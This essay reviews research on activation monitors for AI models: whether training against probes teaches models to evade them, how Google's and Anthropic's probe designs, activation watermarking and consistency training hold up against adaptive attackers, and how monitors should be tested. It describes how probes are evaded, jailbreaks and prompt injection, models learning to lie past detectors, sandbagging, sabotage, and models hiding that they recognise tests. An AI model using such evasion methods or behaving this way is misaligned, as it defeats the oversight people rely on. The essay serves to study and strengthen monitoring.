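Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how it produced that output or on the tools used to analyse the process. Developers use those tools to detect misbehaviour. Training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so developers can no longer see what is happening when they most need to. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes this argument and entirely agrees with it for today's language models.

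*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a simple mathematical model of the problem. Suppose a training method has a 60% chance of producing an aligned model, a 30% chance of producing a schemer that the monitor catches, and a 10% chance of producing one that it misses. If training against the monitor removes the detectable schemers and changes nothing else, the chance of an aligned model rises to 60/70, or 86%, but the chance of an undetected schemer rises from 10% to 14%.

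The calculation leaves out the main hope, that the training turns some would-be schemers into aligned models, though the post considers this later. The argument also depends on how the developer would otherwise respond to an alarm. A developer who discards every flagged model and repeats the same training until one passes will end up with the same 86% and 14%. Leaving the monitor out of training helps only if the developer responds to an alarm by finding and fixing its cause, or by stopping.

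### The case for researching it

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replies to such objections by pointing out that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Internal signals might capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model did the right thing only because it knew someone was watching. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on these signals does more harm than training on outputs. Nanda also doubts that protecting the tools at risk yet justifies such a sacrifice, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough to audit a model.

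The disagreement is fairly narrow. Nanda defends research on these methods but does not know whether using them on the most advanced models would be beneficial overall. Many critics accept some research but worry about where it will lead. One who replied to Nanda's post expects developers to adopt any useful method unless someone has already proved that it hides misbehaviour, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. To this critic, if bad behaviour disappears after training on a model's internals, the obvious possibility is that the internals have become harder to read.

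Nanda thought adding internal signals to the training of leading models would be too disruptive in the near future, though another commenter estimated that the programming would take a few days. By July 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire had announced a private beta of a training platform and a demonstration that used probes to supply rewards, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes the company's long-term aim as using interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of data.

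The September 2026 study's results on refitting bear most directly on the dispute. Nanda worried more about refitted probes than frozen ones, because repeated refitting puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe, but he also suspected that refitting would make the training more effective. The study confirmed that it did. New probes kept working, although some later layers became harder to read when the researchers trained a new probe from scratch after every round. The study ran for 50 rounds on a small model, so it cannot rule out the gradual loss of readability that Nanda expects from longer training. It also did not combine refitting with a reward for undetected lies.

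As a different safeguard, Byrnes proposes letting the monitor's score influence a system's motivations without changing the beliefs that the monitor reads. Training would then have no direct way to disguise those beliefs. Byrnes later added that such a system could still try, by chance, a deceptive plan that the monitor misses, earn a reward for it and repeat it. Cundy and Gleave's experiment had shown something similar. Its detector read a model that training could not alter, but the trained models still learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

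A compromise is to train on some signals and reserve others for checking the result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) favours this approach, and *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that the real danger is training on every reliable method until none is left. This approach works only if a model that learns to evade one monitor does not also evade the others. Nanda hopes that other tools might still work when linear probes fail, but considers this an open question.

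### What developers need to disclose

If a monitor rarely flags a finished model, the model may rarely misbehave, or it may have learned during training to evade the monitor. To interpret the low alarm rate, an outsider needs to know whether the monitor, or another one fitted to similar examples, influenced training in any way. That includes using its scores to choose preferred answers or filter data, because Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade a detector that was used only to help label examples.

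If a monitor influenced training, the developer should disclose whether it was frozen or refitted, how long the training lasted, and what else the model was rewarded for. The developer should also report the detector's true positive rate during training, the training method and the strength of the drift penalty. These details are needed because one model trained with a lie detector lied in 8% of answers and another lied in 93%.

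The developer also needs to identify the model version on which it last fitted the probe and set the threshold. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* goes further and proposes that companies evaluate the version from before any training on interpretability tools, and make it as widely available as the new one. Testing the earlier version would give outsiders a useful baseline, but it could not show whether later training introduced new misbehaviour.

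Training can change a monitor's input even when it never uses the monitor's score. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewarding safe-looking outputs also made the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, look safe, even though the output monitor never had access to it. Probe accuracy fell after Wehner and Fritz trained on a text classifier's preferences, which may be a similar effect in activations. Developers should therefore report any output-based safety training that targets the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

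Developers may not know whether they have trained a model against a monitor. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time. A company's statement that it did not intend to train on a monitor is therefore weaker evidence than records of what each training signal could access.

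The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers measure how well others can monitor a model's written reasoning and publish the results with the model. This is a partial model for reporting on activation monitors. A comparable report would include results from probes that the developer kept out of training and state how often the developer consulted them. The frequency matters because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until a reserved probe stops raising alarms has, in effect, trained against that probe too.

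## Which monitor designs hold up better against an adversary that adapts?

Combining a probe with a text classifier has the strongest record against people trying to beat it. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's version and found one serious weakness. Hiding a secret key in the activations and training the model to process a disguised request like a plain one each made evasion harder too. An ordinary probe did worse even when attackers had no access to it, because they could train a similar one on the same model.

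Bailey and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that attackers can defeat probes and other internal monitors while the model continues to behave harmfully. Aremu and colleagues cite this as the problem their design addresses. The designs below try to make such attacks harder, but each uses more computing, raises more false alarms or reduces the model's abilities.

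### Google's probes for Gemini

Prompt length was a major difficulty for Kramár and colleagues, whose monitors are meant to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, but training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers therefore trained most of their probes on short prompts and looked for architectures that would still work on long ones.

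A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks placed in long prompts, because a few harmful tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%. Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, since any one of a million harmless tokens can score unusually high. One probe of this kind missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

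The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected scores a prompt by its highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, using learned weights. If one harmless token scores 3, its nine neighbours score −0.5 and all ten have equal weight, their average is −0.15, which is below a threshold of zero. Ten consecutive harmful tokens that each score 1 average 1, so they set off an alarm wherever they appear in the prompt. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found a probe of similar quality after trying about 2,500 designs.

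The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also paired the probe with such a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides alone when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and Flash decides the cases in between. The pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and did best when Flash handled about 8% of requests. The margins of error are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

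Google's test of "adaptive red teaming" was weaker than its name suggests, because another model disguised each harmful request only once, with no feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues had first tried a more complicated method that used feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, but it worked no better. The selected probe missed 42% of the disguised requests, while Flash missed 21%. The probe did better than Flash on publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%.

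An attacker who could use the probe's score would presumably do even better, which fits Kramár and colleagues' view that their techniques do little against adaptive attacks. Another of their probes missed only 4% of the disguised requests, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar pair that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 from people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's probe also smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, but it uses activations from every layer instead of one. In a test on recorded attacks, a probe that used every layer missed about 1.4% of them, and probes that used fewer layers did worse.

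The probe checks every exchange as the model writes and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system marked 0.05% of requests to be refused. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a text classifier on every exchange.

Anthropic then offered rewards to people who could get past the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. It took 30 hours to discover. No attack answered all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Because the system stops an answer when it raises an alarm, the testers could presumably tell when it had caught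 them and adjust their next attempt.

This was the lowest rate of serious weaknesses among the four systems that Anthropic compared, but the counts are too small to rank them:

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of text classifiers | 13 | 695,000 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 |

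If the last system were as weak as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time. Even a system as weak as the oldest would do this well about 12% of the time. The results therefore support the claim that adding a probe made the system much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of protection, but they are only weak evidence that it made the system safer.

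Bounty hunters may also be weaker than the most capable attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across all the questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### A secret key in the activations

An ordinary probe uses a direction that the model learned for its own purposes, so anyone with the same model can find roughly the same direction. Activation watermarking, the method that Aremu and colleagues propose, instead trains the model to use a direction that only the provider knows:

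1. A secret key generates a random direction *w* in the space of activations.
2. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards *w* when it writes something harmful and away from *w* when it writes something harmless. A penalty keeps its answers close to the original model's.
3. When the model is in use, the monitor measures how closely the activations *h* align with *w*, averages this over the answer with more weight on later tokens, and raises an alarm above a threshold.

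The measure of alignment is the cosine similarity,

*w*·*h* / (|*w*| |*h*|)

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a direction generated from one key says very little about a direction generated from another.

Aremu and colleagues tested the method on a model with seven billion parameters, using an automated search for prompts that produce harmful answers. In the adaptive version, the search also had to get past a stand-in for the monitor. For the watermark, the stand-in had a different key. For the ordinary probe, it was a probe that the attacker had trained independently. The table gives the share of harmful answers that escaped each monitor at a false positive rate of 1%:

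| Monitor | Ordinary search | Search using a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The ordinary probe's result shows that keeping a probe's weights secret helps little when the model itself is public. The attacker never had the real probe, but raised the evasion rate from 75% to 93% by practising on one they had built themselves.

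The watermark's 37% escape rate under the adaptive search probably overstates its protection, because an attacker can use the ordinary search instead, which escaped the watermark 68% of the time. Aremu and colleagues attribute the drop from 68% to 37% to the secret key. This explains why practising on the wrong key would not help, but not why it would make the attack worse. Part of the gap may be due to the two tests selecting their prompts differently. If attackers use whichever search works better, they escape the watermark 68% of the time and the other monitors 88–93% of the time, which is still an improvement, but a smaller one.

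Practising on several keys at once did not defeat the watermark either. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 got past four stand-ins with different keys, and 6 of those 16 got past a fifth. This 38% success rate is about the same as with one key, but with so few prompts the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

If the key leaks, the attacker can test prompts on the real monitor. Aremu and colleagues report a 100% evasion rate in this case, but only because they kept just the prompts that had already evaded the monitor, so the figure doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find one. The provider can then fine-tune the model with a new key, which took about four hours on one graphics card for this model and would take far more computing for a large one. A new key would not block all the old prompts. When Aremu and colleagues tried prompts made for one key on monitors with other keys,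 24–59% still evaded detection, depending on the pair of keys.

The provider also has to protect the fine-tuned weights. Someone who stole them could probably recover the direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless text, since training made the two very different. The monitor's verdicts need to stay secret too, because Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query it. A provider that blocks every answer the monitor flags reveals those verdicts. The watermark is therefore better suited to silent logging, which lets the provider investigate misuse afterwards but doesn't stop harmful answers from reaching the user.

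The watermark adds almost no computation to each request, but the fine-tuning, which an ordinary probe doesn't need, slightly weakened the model. Its scores fell by 2.2 percentage points on a programming test and 1.7 on school maths problems, and changed less on the other five tests.

### Probing the start of the answer

A monitor can also run after the model begins to answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a linear probe that checks the activations at the first few tokens of the answer and replaces the answer with a refusal if the score is too high. The hope was that even if an attack made the prompt's activations look harmless, later activations would reveal it once the model had started to comply.

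The first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported that when attackers chose their attempts with the probe in mind, the probe caught 65% of attempts on Llama and none on Mistral. In November, Mitra withdrew support for all the paper's experimental results after finding errors in the evaluation code. Neither figure is now evidence for or against the design, and the difference between the models may not be real.

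The paper's theoretical result does not depend on that code. It concerns defences that compare one layer's activations with a region typical of harmless requests and act only when the activations are outside it. Such a defence cannot detect an attack that puts the activations inside the region, whether the defence checks the prompt or every token of the answer. This follows almost directly from how these defences work, and it does not show how hard it is to construct such an attack while keeping the answer harmful. But it means that checking the answer rather than the prompt will not necessarily catch more attacks.

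### Changing the model instead of watching it

Activation consistency training makes the model harder to manipulate but does not flag attacks. Training a model against a refitted probe also made models more resistant to standard attacks in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) starts with pairs of prompts, each containing a plain harmful request that the model usually refuses and a disguised version that it obeys.

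The two prompts end with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. Training reduces the squared distance between the activations at those tokens:

Σ |*h*(disguised) − *h*(plain)|²

where the sum runs over the shared tokens and every layer. If two activations are (2, 1) for the disguised request and (1, 3) for the plain one, they contribute 1² + 2² = 5. The activations for the plain request come from the original model and stay fixed, so the model can lower the total only by processing the disguised request more like the plain one. It should then refuse both.

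The same method can defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or other data that the model processes. Here the plain prompt contains the user's task without the planted instructions, and during training the model learns to respond as though they were absent.

Shah and colleagues tested five reasoning models against another language model that they had trained, separately for each defended model, to produce successful attacks. For jailbreaks, the attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and one success was enough. For prompt injection it had eight attempts. The table gives the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded at least once:

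| Model | Jailbreaks, undefended | Jailbreaks, defended | Injections, undefended | Injections, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 100% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 100% | 96% |

The defence against jailbreaks did impressively well given that the attacker had practised on the defended model, but the protection against prompt injection was partial at best. Training against jailbreaks also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about three to eight percentage points, a larger side effect than the watermark's. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who have the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a prompt would work, so the results apply mainly to models that outsiders can use but not download.

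The defence that does better on a fixed set of attacks sometimes does worse against an attacker trained to beat it. Shah and colleagues compared their activation-based method with one that trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, without looking at its activations. On GPT-OSS-20B, the answer-based method let through 4% of a fixed set of injections, compared with 30% for the activation-based method. Against the trained attacker, the answer-based method failed in 57% of cases, compared with 37% for the activation-based method.

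### Comparing the designs

These designs faced different attackers on different models and kinds of harm, so their success rates cannot rank them. The table sets out what each one requires and the hardest test described above:

| Design | What must stay secret | Cost | False alarms | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's selected probe | Model weights, probe | Almost no extra computing | 0.7% of ordinary coding requests | One disguised version of each request, made without feedback from the probe; 42% missed |
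| Anthropic's probe and classifier | Model weights, probe, classifier | Extra classifier on 5.5% of traffic | At most 0.05% of traffic | 1,736 hours of human attacks; one serious weakness |
| Activation watermark | Key, fine-tuned weights, verdicts | Fine-tuning; up to 2.2 points on ability tests | Set to 1% | Automated search without the key; 37–68% escaped |
| Consistency training | Model weights | Fine-tuning; 3–8 points on MMLU | Raises no alarms | Trained attacker; 0–33% of jailbreaks and 37–96% of injections succeeded |

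Google and Anthropic would keep their models' weights secret anyway, and this helps protect their activation monitors because an outsider without the weights cannot train a stand-in probe on the model's activations. Leaked weights are hard to replace, whereas a leaked watermark key can be replaced with another round of fine-tuning. A company that serves a publicly available model can't rely on secret weights, so a watermark helps most there.

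Comparisons of monitors should include false alarms, because a monitor can resist evasion simply by flagging too much. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) gives an extreme example. Researchers trained a probe to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The probe separated a sandbagging model from the original model with an AUROC of 100%, even after edits to the text that might have hidden the behaviour. But it also flagged at least 99% of examples from two models fine-tuned in harmless ways. Because the probe was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging, its resistance to the edits is little evidence that it can detect sandbagging reliably.

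### When combined monitors fail together

Combining monitors, like combining backdoor detectors, helps most when they miss different attacks. If the provider flags everything that either monitor flags, false alarms also increase unless it makes both thresholds stricter.

Anthropic's recorded attacks suggest that a probe and a text classifier combine well. Their scores were less strongly correlated than those of two text classifiers, which helps explain why they worked better together. But nobody designed those attacks to fool both monitors at once, and an adaptive attacker would look for ones that both miss. Combining monitors may also help less as they improve. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found this with 24 text monitors, and found that the more skilled ones agreed more often.

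Running the monitors in stages saves money, but an attack that fools the first monitor never reaches the second. In Anthropic's system, the text classifier never checks the 94.5% of exchanges that the probe scores lowest. Anthropic reduces this risk by sending on about 100 times as many exchanges as it finally refuses, so an attacker has to make the activations look ordinary, not just slightly less suspicious. Google's pair has the same weakness, because Flash never checks a request that the probe is confident is harmless. Running the classifier on everything would close this gap but lose most of the savings.

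Monitors that rely on the same evidence can also fail together. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied text monitors that approve or block payments, each using one of three independent records. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved worked through one record and fooled only the monitors that used it. A rule that required approval based on at least two records was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

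Even so, one attack caused so many monitors to block a correct payment that the remaining approvals all came from a single record. No rule for combining the 12 language-model monitors could withstand every attack in the study. Zanolini solved this by adding a simple program that compares the payment details directly and is unaffected by persuasive text.

A probe and a text classifier that monitor the same chat are less independent than Zanolini's monitors, because both rely entirely on that conversation. An attacker who disguises the conversation well enough may fool both, even if they process it very differently. For an AI agent, a provider could add a check based on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a log of the files the agent changed or the payments it made.

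## How should an activation monitor be tested before anyone relies on it?

Before anyone relies on an activation monitor, independent testers should try it against attackers who know how it works. They should use the alarm threshold its operator will use and a pass rule that nobody can change afterwards. The hardest part is obtaining examples of the misbehaviour that matters most, because strategic deception by a model is difficult to confirm. Harmful actions are also rare in real traffic, so even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms, and the number of false alarms hardly changes when someone starts to evade the monitor.

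### The claim and the decision

A test should start from the decision the monitor will inform, such as whether to block an answer or send it to a reviewer. "The probe detects deception" is too vague to support that decision. A testable claim would be that, on coding tasks, the probe flags at least 80% of the runs in which the agent deletes files without permission, does so before the deletion, and flags at most 1% of other runs.

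Gao proposes that developers write down eight such choices before testing, including what counts as one case. This matters because false alarms accumulate over the steps of a task, so a claimed rate of 5% per step can mean a much higher rate per task.

The test should also compare the probe with a good text monitor that uses the same text at the same moment, to show what the activations add. In Gao's test on high-stakes requests, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms under 5%, text features alone caught 38% of cases, and adding activations raised this to 64%. In the test on agents that obey planted instructions, adding activations brought no improvement.

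The claim should also say which part of the system the testers examined. In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the report to say that its attack testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. This matters because a monitoring system can fail even if nobody fools the monitor, for example if some activity never reaches it.

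### The adversary's knowledge and access

The test plan needs to state who might try to evade the monitor, what they know, how many attempts they get and whether they can see its verdicts. For a monitor that watches customers, testers should have a customer's access plus a full description of the monitoring method. If the product reveals alarms to customers, for example by cutting off an answer, testers should see them too.

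Giving testers more access than a real adversary would have is the cautious choice, because a monitor that withstands the stronger attack should withstand the weaker one. But it can lead a developer to reject a monitor that would have worked well enough. Developers can avoid having to choose a single level of access by testing at two levels and reporting both results.

When the adversary is the model itself, testers can't instruct it to try its hardest to evade the monitor. They need examples of the model misbehaving without being told to, or a substitute for them.

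### Why genuine positives are scarce

People can write positive examples for a monitor for harmful requests, but examples of deception are much harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, by which they mean systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

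A model that gets past a monitor may be acting on reflex. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but unlike a poker player who bluffs, it doesn't adjust its behaviour to what they are thinking. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained on biased loan decisions while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit that happened to earn rewards. To find out which, researchers would need further experiments that change the situation and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

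Some apparent lies are role-play. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty test, the model plays a guard at a secret facility, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely but surrounded the answer with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

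A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. It may therefore be a mistake to label "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini gives another name elsewhere.

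Wrong labels can make a monitor's test score too low or too high. If half of the examples labeled as lies are role-play, a monitor that detects only real deception will seem to miss half of the lies, while one that detects fiction may get a high score.

Labels are easier to obtain when a monitor claims to detect something narrower. Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect only statements that the model represents as false. In their training data, something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result, usually contradicts the statement, so anyone can check the label by reading the text. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. For lies that the text does not reveal, they asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times, kept the question only if all ten answers agreed, and then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer.

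Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising, but they expect reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs to cause problems here too. The approach also misses deception that uses only true statements. A developer who tests the narrower claim should make only that claim.

### What models built to misbehave can stand in for

Researchers can train a model to misbehave and then test whether a monitor detects the misbehavior. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model used feminine forms when it translated a sentence into French, and its written reasoning gave the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly for the user's gender, it said it didn't know. The translation is useful evidence because it shows that the belief affects the model's behavior beyond the denial.

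Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in testing lie detectors. Confirming that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so the confirmed examples are all lies that some method can already expose. The test therefore leaves out lies that no method can expose, and the measured detection rate likely overstates how well the monitor would catch them.

Models trained to misbehave are reasonable for testing whether a monitor detects the behaviour they were trained to show. For a monitor meant to catch agents deleting files, it matters little whether the agent planned the deletion or learned it as a habit. These models are poor for testing whether a monitor detects strategic deception, because the training may have produced only a habit. Even if the monitor misses the behaviour, the result is ambiguous, since a detector of strategic deception might be right to ignore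 habits.

They also work well for comparing monitors, provided the test includes models retrained in harmless ways. Otherwise a monitor can score well by detecting that a model has been retrained, as the sandbagging probe in the last section did.

### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which leaves few harmful cases for the monitor to detect. In any that remain, the model's activations may also reflect that it recognises the test, and a monitor trained on them could learn to detect that recognition instead of the misbehaviour.

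Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, and newer models from each company did better than older ones. Part of the signal was accidental, because about 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations came from which model had written the transcript.

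Better simulation helps up to a point. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute simulated the use of Anthropic's coding assistant inside the company. To check the simulation's realism, they had a model re-enact real coding tasks from their own staff in it. They then showed three Claude models pairs of real and simulated transcripts side by side. Most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time.

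The institute's test gave models opportunities to sabotage safety research, and the Claude models could still tell those transcripts from ordinary use, often citing the sensitive, high-stakes subject. Making the test environment more realistic can't fix this, because the task itself is unusual. Souly and colleagues add that the test may still be informative if the model would meet the same task in real use, since the model would be equally suspicious there.

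The testers found no confirmed sabotage by the Claude models or GPT-5 in this test, but acknowledge that a model that sabotages only when confident of escaping notice could have passed. With reasoning switched on, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the testers could not read its reasoning.

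Counting how often a model mentions being tested can mislead even when its reasoning is available. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites the institute's results for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but its rate of unprompted mentions was 2.3%, down from 11.0%. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested and does not always express it.

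Using activations to tell whether a model recognises a test does not yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. They tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool on activations from before the sign appeared, and none predicted it reliably. They had built all the tools on the original model, which had not learned to associate the sign with tests. Even so, they describe the setting as easy in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous clues.

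Testers can at least measure how far the test differs from real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in its safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests. A model may recognise a test without saying so, so testers should also ask it afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes methods that build tests from real material, such as having the new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed. Models then think they are being tested at a rate close to that in real traffic.

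The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour varies. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and suspicion does not always make a model more careful. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct behaviour in the test, then decided that the test probably called for the unsafe action and carried it out.

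Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that no finite amount of observed behaviour, however realistic the test, can distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Looking inside the model adds evidence, but if one kind of probe finds no sign that the model recognises the test, another kind still might.

### Holding data back

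A developer needs separate data for fitting the monitor, setting its threshold and running the final test. An independent team should keep the final test cases and run the monitor on them itself, as NIST did with hidden models in TrojAI.

No request should appear in both the training set and the test set, even if the two are stored in separate files. Gao checked a published benchmark for predicting refusals and found that 207 of the 969 requests in its official test set were also in its training set. Removing them made little difference to the results in this case, but nobody could have known that without checking. The test should also include whole types of misbehaviour, and whole ways of producing it, that are absent from the training data, because a real adversary won't limit itself to the types the developer collected.

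The harmless cases need the same care. On one agent benchmark, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds that should have kept false alarms below 10%. On new tasks, the monitors that used activations raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. If the new tasks were like the old ones, a rate that high would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the tasks evidently differed.

### Rounds between developers and testers

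*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to organise the test as a contest between two teams. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. A blue team of the same size had to identify them. A referee enforced the limits on both teams and scored the result.

The teams first played an easy trial game to check the handover and look for information leaks between them. The blue team had 40 person-hours for the trial, 160 for the first phase of the final game, and 80 for a second phase with greater access to the models. It could prepare its methods before the timed work began. The red team could give harmless models odd habits, so the blue team could not win by flagging everything suspicious. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

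Taylor and colleagues say they cannot give statistical guarantees because their game had only ten models and one blue team. They tried more methods after the game, when everyone knew the answers, and warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

A test of an activation monitor could use the same roles. The developers submit a fixed version of the monitor, and independent testers with a stated budget try to produce harmful behaviour that it does not flag. The referee holds the labels and confirms that each unflagged case is harmful, since an attack that makes the model useless does not count as evasion. The referee should also check for loopholes in the scoring, such as the 2022 rule that rewarded an AUROC below 50%.

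The developers then study the failures, revise the monitor and submit it again. Each round requires new cases, because those from earlier rounds have become training material. The testers should have the last turn before anyone decides whether to use the monitor, because real adversaries will act after its release. If testing stops after a successful repair, nobody knows how long that repair would have held up against new attacks.

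### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches nine harmful actions and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If someone then finds a way to evade it and detection falls to 30%, the results look like this:

| | 90% detection | 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
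| Harmful actions caught | 9 | 3 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 7 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total alarms | about 10,009 | about 10,003 |

Chance alone would make the number of false alarms vary by about 100 from one batch of a million actions to the next, so nobody would notice a drop of six. An operator can learn more by regularly running known harmful cases through the monitor. If it used to catch 90 out of 100 and now catches 30, something has gone wrong. This test would reveal damage from a model update, for example, but not an evasion method that the known cases don't use.

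The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the standard formula, where π is the share of all cases that are harmful:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the example, precision is 0.09% before the evasion and 0.03% after it. With the same error rates, a monitor tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases would have a precision of 99%, but that figure would not predict how it performs in use.

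When sabotage is rare, most of the flags raised by human auditors can also be false alarms. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

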